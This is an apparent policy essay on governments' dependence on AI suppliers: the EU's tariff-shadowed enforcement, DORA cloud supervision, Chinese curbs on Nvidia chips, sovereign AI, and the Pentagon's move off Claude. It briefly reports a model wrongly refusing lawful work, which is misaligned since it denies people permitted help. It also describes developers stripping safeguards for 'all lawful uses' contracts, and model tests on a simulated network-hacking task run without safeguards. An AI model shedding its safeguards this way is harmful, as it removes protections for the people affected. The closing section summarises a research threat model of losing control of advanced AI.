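In July 2026 the European Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law on competition among large online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". On 24 July he announced a Section 301 investigation of European trade practices (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). Section 301 of US trade law lets the government impose tariffs after such an investigation.

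The threat covered digital rules in general, so an official preparing an AI Act case has to take it into account. The Financial Times reported in September that tariff threats had influenced the Commission's handling of American technology companies for 18 months and divided its staff over how firmly to enforce new rules. One official said of technology, "We avoid unnecessary provocations," as translated in Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's top competition official, denied that such pressure stopped the Commission from opening investigations.

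Both accounts could be true, because the Commission can open a case and still pursue it slowly. The Google fine shows that the threats didn't stop enforcement altogether. Washington also hasn't fully carried out its threats. In August the US trade office said it planned to open the investigation soon, according to iPress' *Трамп знову посилює торговельні погрози. Цього разу Європа не ведеться*, a summary of a Politico article. On 28 November, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging Trump to open it formally.

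Europeans were meanwhile stalling, waiting for R in the formula to fall. The US Supreme Court had struck down Trump's largest tariffs, and they expected the November elections to weaken him. The reported plan for formal AI cases came a month after his party lost both houses of Congress. That timing fits a strategy of delay, but it also fits a small office that received its powers in August and needed time to ask questions and read the answers. The pace of the two cases in 2027 will be better evidence of which explanation is right, particularly if Washington opens its investigation and the Commission carries on.

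### Supervising the banks' cloud providers

A government has more control over its own banks than over an American cloud company, so financial supervisors can use the banks to influence the cloud company. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. In November that year, the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial system. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as European companies such as SAP and Deutsche Telekom. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, though banks can buy their models through some of the designated cloud providers.

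Each supplier has a lead supervisor, which can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes to security or subcontracting. Banks can keep using a supplier based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of its designation, which gives supervisors a local company to deal with.

If a supplier withholds information or refuses an inspection, the supervisor can charge it a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. The maximum over 180 days is about half a percent of annual turnover. The penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that answers every question but rejects the supervisor's recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow them or explain why not.

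As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend their use of a supplier's service, wholly or in part, and ultimately to end their contracts with the supplier. This avoids the problem of jurisdiction, since a French bank has to obey its supervisor even if the US government objects.

An order to leave a cloud provider is hard to carry out because the banks would all be leaving at once. A bank's exit plan may say that it can move its payment systems to another cloud within 18 months, but the plan probably assumes that engineers and spare capacity will be available. If 200 banks received the same order, they would compete for both. Most would probably move to one of the two other big American providers, so the financial system would depend on fewer companies than before. A rushed move could also cause the outages that supervisors are meant to prevent. DORA therefore requires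 the authorities to give banks enough time to adjust, which makes the order safer but less of a threat to the provider.

A threat to suspend some of a supplier's services is more believable than a threat to suspend all of them. The authorities could, for example, stop banks from using one new AI service until the supplier fixed it, but leave the banks' payment systems alone.

Britain has a similar regime, also in force since January 2025. The Treasury must first designate a supplier as critical. The financial regulators can then set standards for it, demand tests and incident reports, and investigate it. They can also publicly censure the supplier or restrict the services it provides to financial firms. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any company, and asked it to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of the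 year.

### China and Nvidia

China is the hardest case to explain with a simple theory of dependence. It has a vast market and its own chipmakers, and its government doesn't need to persuade a court, but its AI companies want American chips that they can't fully replace.

In July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia said it could resume selling its H20 chip to China, the country's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Over the following months, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state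 funding had to use Chinese AI chips.

China then partly relented. After Trump allowed sales of the stronger H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told to block the chip. Two weeks later, in late January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved purchases of several hundred thousand H200s, mainly by China's largest internet companies.

The obvious explanation is that China needed the chips. Chinese factories could not make enough advanced chips, and the approvals went to companies that were training large models and had the most to lose from a shortage. Officials gave no such relief to state-funded data centres, where they could more easily accept slower Chinese hardware.

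But few of the H200s had reached China by July, as Commerce told Congress, and Nvidia later stopped shipping them. If Beijing had been desperate, it would presumably have done more to get the chips in. American conditions on the sales may also have kept some out. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or buy smuggled ones, which made an official ban less harmful to them. The January approvals coincided with a visit to China by Nvidia's chief executive and came before a planned summit with Trump, so they may have been a diplomatic gesture that conceded little.

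The need for Nvidia's chips probably explains who got an exemption better than it explains when the policy changed. It also doesn't show that Beijing gave up its original demand, because Beijing may have cared less about that demand than about moving buyers towards Chinese chips. Nvidia responded to the security questions with denials, and no public evidence shows that it changed a chip to satisfy the regulator.

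Congress wants exported chips to report their location, while the Chinese regulator wants proof that they can't. A supplier facing such opposite demands has to give up one market or sell different products in each. Its home government can usually do it more harm than the foreign one can.

### What a national alternative would change

Many governments have responded by funding their own AI, often called "sovereign AI". These projects remove quite different dependencies. Most of the cost estimates below are from Woodward and Rogoyski.

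| Project | Approximate cost | What it protects against | What the state still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company's data centre on national soil | Normal cloud prices or somewhat more | Some risks to data held abroad | The cloud company, Washington and imported chips |
| A national data centre with 100,000 advanced chips | $3 billion to $5 billion | Disputes with a foreign cloud company | Imported chips and, usually, foreign models |
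| An open-weight model on national servers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a hosted model by its developer or home government | Imported chips and someone else's next model |
| A new frontier model | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus the data centre | Dependence on foreign developers | Imported chips and scarce researchers |

The cheapest kind of "sovereign cloud", in which an American company stores a country's data locally, does the least to keep that data from American authorities. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, they can demand data that an American company controls even when it is stored abroad. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never be passed to American authorities without France's consent.

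Even governments with large budgets face this problem. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. To get American chips for its planned data centres, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

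The EU hopes to raise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would hold fewer chips than xAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. By the time the data centres open, the leading developers will have advanced further. The money could instead pay for ordinary security work, such as replacing old systems and installing patches, which would stop many of the attacks governments now suffer.

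Supporters of building an alternative to a foreign product can point to satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe, despite being an ally, built Galileo. Galileo was expensive and duplicated a free service, but the United States can no longer switch off Europe's satellite navigation. An alternative can also improve a state's bargaining position without replacing the foreign product.

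The alternative doesn't have to be the most capable model either, because sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first don't require it. Better methods alone have been halving the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that needs too much computing power today should need about an eighth as much in two years.

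Kimi K3, an open-weight model that China's Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, illustrates the gap. British and American government testers gave it a 32-step task on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The American models ran without their usual safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. Kimi K3 would be a serious fallback for a defender, though less capable than the leading American models.

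A state that relies on Chinese open-weight models becomes dependent on the Chinese government, which could forbid its companies to publish new ones. In July, the US government was also considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own lawful copies of the weights and the servers to run them. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that the June ban has already led European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese ones.

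For most importing states, running an open-weight model for essential work is probably the best value. It costs a small fraction of a frontier programme and removes the risk that appeared in June. The state would still need foreign chips, but an export ban wouldn't stop the ones already installed, so the state would have years rather than hours to find another source.

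## Keeping a usable alternative

A government can credibly threaten to drop an AI supplier only if its offices could keep working afterwards. Preparing for that takes months, so an agency has to begin before a dispute starts. The Pentagon did most of this work too late. It announced agreements to run other companies' AI on its classified networks on 1 May 2026, two months after excluding Anthropic, and stopped using Claude in early October, about five weeks behind schedule.

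### Six measures and their costs

In the earlier invented example, a ministry would lose $600 million by removing its model supplier overnight, but enforcing its security rule was worth only $300 million, so the supplier could ignore the threat. Suppose the ministry keeps a second supplier running and practises the switch, which cuts the loss from disruption to $200 million. The ministry would now go through with the removal. The supplier would lose $400 million by refusing and $100 million by complying, so it should comply, and the ministry may never have to switch. If the alternative costs $40 million a year, it pays for itself as long as the ministry wins one demand of this size every seven and a half years.

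An agency would take the measures below roughly in this order.

| Measure | Main cost | Dependence it reduces | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wide use before approval | Staff wait longer for useful tools | Operational, by keeping it from growing | "Pilots" with thousands of users and no end date |
| Portable data and interfaces | Engineering work, and doing without features that only one supplier offers | Operational and economic | Nobody has loaded the exported data into another product |
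| A second supplier already running | Duplicate fees, security reviews and training | Operational and economic | A signed contract, but no security clearance or regular users |
| A rehearsed switch | Staff time and some lost work | Operational | A written plan with no measured results |
| In-house technical staff | Salaries | Informational | A team that only manages contracts |
| An open-weight model as a fallback | Servers, upkeep and weaker results on hard tasks | Operational and economic | Weights in storage, with no servers reserved to run them |

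Holding back wide use is easier when reviews are quick, as the GCC High case showed. New suppliers say the Pentagon now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in under three months, down from 18 months or more, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The shorter wait leaves less time for staff to be tempted to start early, but it could also mean that reviewers check less.

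For portability, an agency needs its prompts, test cases and usage logs, as well as its files, in a form that another product can read. Its software should connect to the model through a layer that the agency controls, so that engineers can change one connection rather than rewrite every application. They would still have to test everything again, because two models can respond differently to the same prompt.

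That testing can take a lot of staff time. The Pentagon said in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on GenAI.mil in five months. Checking 200,000 agents on a new model, at 15 minutes each, would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of one person's working time. Staff have probably abandoned most of these agents, but someone would still have to identify the ones that matter.

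Well before its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed prototype contracts in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes them from more than 400 pages of released documents. Yet Claude was the only model on the classified network until early 2026. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the government still hadn't cleared ChatGPT for top-secret work that February. A second supplier is useful in a dispute only if it already has clearance and handles some of the real work, perhaps a fifth.

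An exit plan should specify who moves which tasks, in what order, and how long the old supplier must keep the service running. An agency can rehearse the plan by deciding what counts as acceptable work, then doing its essential tasks on the second supplier's product for a week. Contractors have to take part too, since the Pentagon's hardest job was removing Claude from Palantir's Maven platform.

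Goodwin and Salem want the government to employ career staff who can design and develop its AI tools, starting with national security, so it doesn't depend on private companies' foundation models. Building a frontier model would be far too expensive for most agencies, but a team of 20 engineers at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year and could run tests, read security logs and maintain the connecting layer.

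The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026) argues that agencies should have to show that they, rather than the vendor, hold the "operational keys". The piece promotes one vendor, Cohere, but its idea makes a good test of whether agency staff can revoke a supplier's access and restore the service without calling the supplier.

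The last measure is for the agency to keep a model's weights on its own servers. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding the weights no longer depends on a vendor's policies, its finances or its employees' security clearances. The weights are easy to store, since those of the top open models take up about one terabyte. But serving thousands of people at once takes many more chips than serving a few, so an agency has to decide in advance which work the fallback will cover.

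Grogan also says open models have matched commercial ones on most tasks. That may be true of routine office work, but the government tests of Kimi K3 found a clear gap in hacking. A stored model also becomes outdated. Local weights solve only part of the problem that worried the D.C. Circuit. They prevent the developer from pushing updates, an ability that counted against Anthropic according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but any flaw from the original training would remain.

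### The agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon first cleared seven companies to run their AI on networks for secret data and on the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Oracle joined a few hours later. Some already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or what it would pay.

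The announcement gave the purpose as "lawful operational use", close to the wording that Anthropic had refused. It also promised an architecture that would prevent "AI vendor lock". Emil Michael, the under secretary, said relying on any one partner was irresponsible. In September he said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model could have fallen behind its competitors.

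Not all eight companies are replacements for Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle supply the clouds that models run in, though they also build models. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not released a model when it signed, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, named four sources of the models then in use: xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

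### Replacing Claude

Hegseth's six-month deadline ran out in late August. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Michael's remarks in November left it unclear when the military had stopped using Claude, but an official had told the BBC on 5 October that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites BBC sources who said that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Their account is hard to reconcile with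 Michael's. Palantir may have made other models standard while some analysts kept using Claude, but no public record shows whether this happened.

Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar said the replacement had no operational impact. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Neither man is neutral, because Michael helped to exclude Anthropic and Sankar says the ability to switch models has driven Palantir's commercial growth. In the spring, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives. Opinions may have changed as the other models improved, but the department hasn't published a comparison of speed or errors.

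One official told Vincent that a job that took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription took four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, which couldn't work inside an email inbox or connect to other software. A department can buy an excellent second model and still get little from it without those connections.

The replacement appears to have worked well enough to keep Maven running. But it wasn't ready when the department made its threat in February, and preparing it took more than seven months. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at CSET, told the BBC that the delay showed these tools "are not just plug and play".

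The department should be able to replace the next model faster, because Maven's users can now choose among several. But it has become more dependent on Maven itself. In March it reportedly made Palantir's platform a "program of record", a status that eases its adoption across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). A threat to remove Palantir would have much the same weakness as the threat to remove Claude.

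### Whether more suppliers mean more leverage

A second supplier makes a threat more believable because the government would lose less by carrying it out, but it doesn't reduce what the first supplier would lose by complying. Valinsky (2026), in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, suggested that signing so many competitors could give the administration leverage, because Anthropic was missing out on substantial revenue. The agreements helped the Pentagon manage without Anthropic, but by December the company still hadn't dropped its two limits.

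Having several suppliers protects an agency less if they share a cloud or a chip maker. Suppose an agency uses two models, and each has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The agency would lose both in 1% of years. If both models run in the same company's cloud, and there is also a 5% chance of losing that cloud, the figure rises to about 6%, and most of that risk comes from the cloud.

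Dependence on a shared chip maker is a slower danger, because installed chips keep working during a dispute. The dispute would first limit suppliers' expansion. Google would be less exposed than OpenAI because it has its own chips.

Extra suppliers also don't help if they all refuse the same term. If every developer rejected a demand for its training records, the agency would have no supplier to switch to and would need a law or a different demand. On usage limits, however, OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard, even though Altman claimed the same two limits as Anthropic when OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, according to WHEE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. A buyer needs only one adequate supplier, so companies' similar public principles don't protect a safeguard if one of them will accept weaker contract language.

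The company willing to meet a government demand will often be the one that can do so most easily. Competition can therefore raise or lower safety standards, depending on what the government asks for. A demand for better security favours companies whose security is already good, while a demand for fewer refusals favours companies that care least about their safeguards.

The Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. Albergotti reported that Google and xAI had agreed to "all lawful uses" by February 2026 and had removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI accepted the same clause for GenAI.mil but offered ordinary ChatGPT with its usual safeguards, which could still refuse some requests. Some OpenAI employees thought the company should take part so that xAI's Grok didn't gain an advantage. Competition can weaken safeguards in this way, because employees who dislike a contract may still support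 it if they expect a less careful company to win it instead.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document from around the same time included a request that OpenAI's model have "minimal refusal rates". Biddle obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit that had asked only for final contracts. OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the clause and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later said to disregard that. If OpenAI is right, a supplier could still refuse such a clause and keep the work.

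Altman expected xAI to do whatever the government wanted, but Business Today (2026) also quotes his hope that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Fortune (2026) describes this stack as layers of technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use, and reports that the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own. On this view, a developer can keep its safeguards and still win government business while its model is clearly better, but each safeguard loses it more business as competitors catch up.

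To avoid rewarding the least careful supplier, an agency can set minimum safeguards in the tender and let companies compete above them. It also has to measure wrongful refusals separately from justified ones. A single refusal rate would count against a supplier both when its model wrongly refuses a lawful request to summarise a disease report and when it rightly refuses to help an employee break into a colleague's files.

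### The cost of holding back

Some people who worry about AI risks want governments to adopt AI faster. They argue that a state working at its old pace won't be able to respond to AI-driven crises, or to supervise companies that use AI to act far faster than inspectors can follow. Officials with little experience of these products may also be easier for suppliers to mislead, because they can't judge sales claims or tell whether a competitor's product would meet their needs.

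Waiting can also lead to worse dependence later. After a visible failure or a sudden crisis, an agency may buy whatever it can get and skip the security review. Agencies that adopt AI gradually have time to train staff and learn which uses are safe. These are strong reasons not to refuse AI outright, especially for a regulator, which needs to understand what it regulates.

They are weaker reasons for letting one product spread across a whole department before anyone has approved it. A few hundred people in a pilot can learn how a tool fails, and a testing institute can learn about a model that no ministry uses. But problems with cost, capacity and old databases may appear only when thousands of people use the system every day, so an agency eventually has to accept some dependence to learn more.

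One defence official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before submitting it. The official wants to force them to learn a new skill, and the rule probably does. But if nobody on the team ever works without AI, the team will be less able to carry on when the tool fails. Goodwin and Salem cite research finding that people tend to trust AI recommendations over human judgement even when they know the AI may be wrong, which makes it hard to stop handing over more decisions. An agency could keep the rule and still have staff do some essential tasks without AI every few months.

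### Options that may be hard to recover

A government can usually switch suppliers, though with some difficulty. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) addresses a larger risk, that a government could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI at all if it later decides that further development is too dangerous. Barnett argues that some steps to preserve this ability are fairly easy now and will be much harder later. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict international limits on AI.

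Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. Governments can find and monitor the chips used for training because they are in large data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch far smaller groups of chips, and they have no reliable way to confirm that every copy of the weights is gone. Barnett therefore proposes that governments ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance.

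Better training methods would gradually make a fixed limit less effective. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. The same job would take about 370 chips after three years at the slow rate, or fewer than three chips after two years at the fast rate. The range is so wide that nobody can say with confidence how long the limit would be useful.

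The paper lists 15 ways of losing control and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Six are difficult, including losing track of existing chips, and four are reversible. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements. The paper also says that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early.

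That uncertainty could justify almost any precaution, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that the early steps are cheap. The claim is plausible for location tracking. The network of servers would cost a few million dollars a year, and every untracked chip sold now adds to the stock that officials may later have to find. But Barnett wants new chips to work only if they constantly prove their location. That requirement goes well beyond the tracking bill in Congress and raises the same objections as a kill switch.

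Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the immediate losses from restraint grow, and people who benefit from AI may oppose it. Investors who funded data centres expecting continued progress would presumably object too. The Pentagon case supports part of this, though dependence on one supplier looks much easier to reverse than dependence on AI in general. The department replaced Claude with other AI within eight months, but nothing suggests that it could easily have gone back to working without any.

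However, Barnett's own plan makes this premise less threatening, because it would let people keep using existing models that weren't dangerous. Under a limit on training new models, a hospital would keep the one it relies on today and lose only the improvements it expected. People usually fight harder to keep something they already use than to get something better. The premise is strongest for militaries, which could fear that a rival was secretly training a better model.

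The paper rates AI companies' political influence as reversible but doesn't explain why. It says these companies' leaders tend to believe in advanced AI and expect to gain from it, so they will lobby against restraint and may use their systems to sway the public. Nvidia's recent history supports the rating. The company helped defeat a chip bill in 2025, then lost much of its influence within a year. But that loss took a scandal and an election, and governments can't plan on either.

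Influence can also do lasting damage before it fades. In Barnett's chart of how the problems interact, company influence, which is reversible, worsens societal dependence, which is difficult to reverse. For example, companies kept selling chips while the industry resisted the tracking bill, and Nvidia's cryptographic proof of identity doesn't work on its older generations of chips. Congress can pass a law after a company loses influence, but the chips sold in the meantime will still be in circulation.

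Barnett's advice also conflicts with some of the measures that protect an agency from its suppliers. Barnett wants chipmaking to stay concentrated and small buyers to rent computing power from large clouds instead of owning chips. An agency worried about being cut off would want more chipmakers to choose from and a fallback on its own servers. It could keep that fallback under Barnett's plan if the model wasn't dangerous and the government let inspectors monitor any large group of chips. For a military data centre, that would mean admitting inspectors from rival states. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites, but doubts that today's leaders would agree to anything similar yet.
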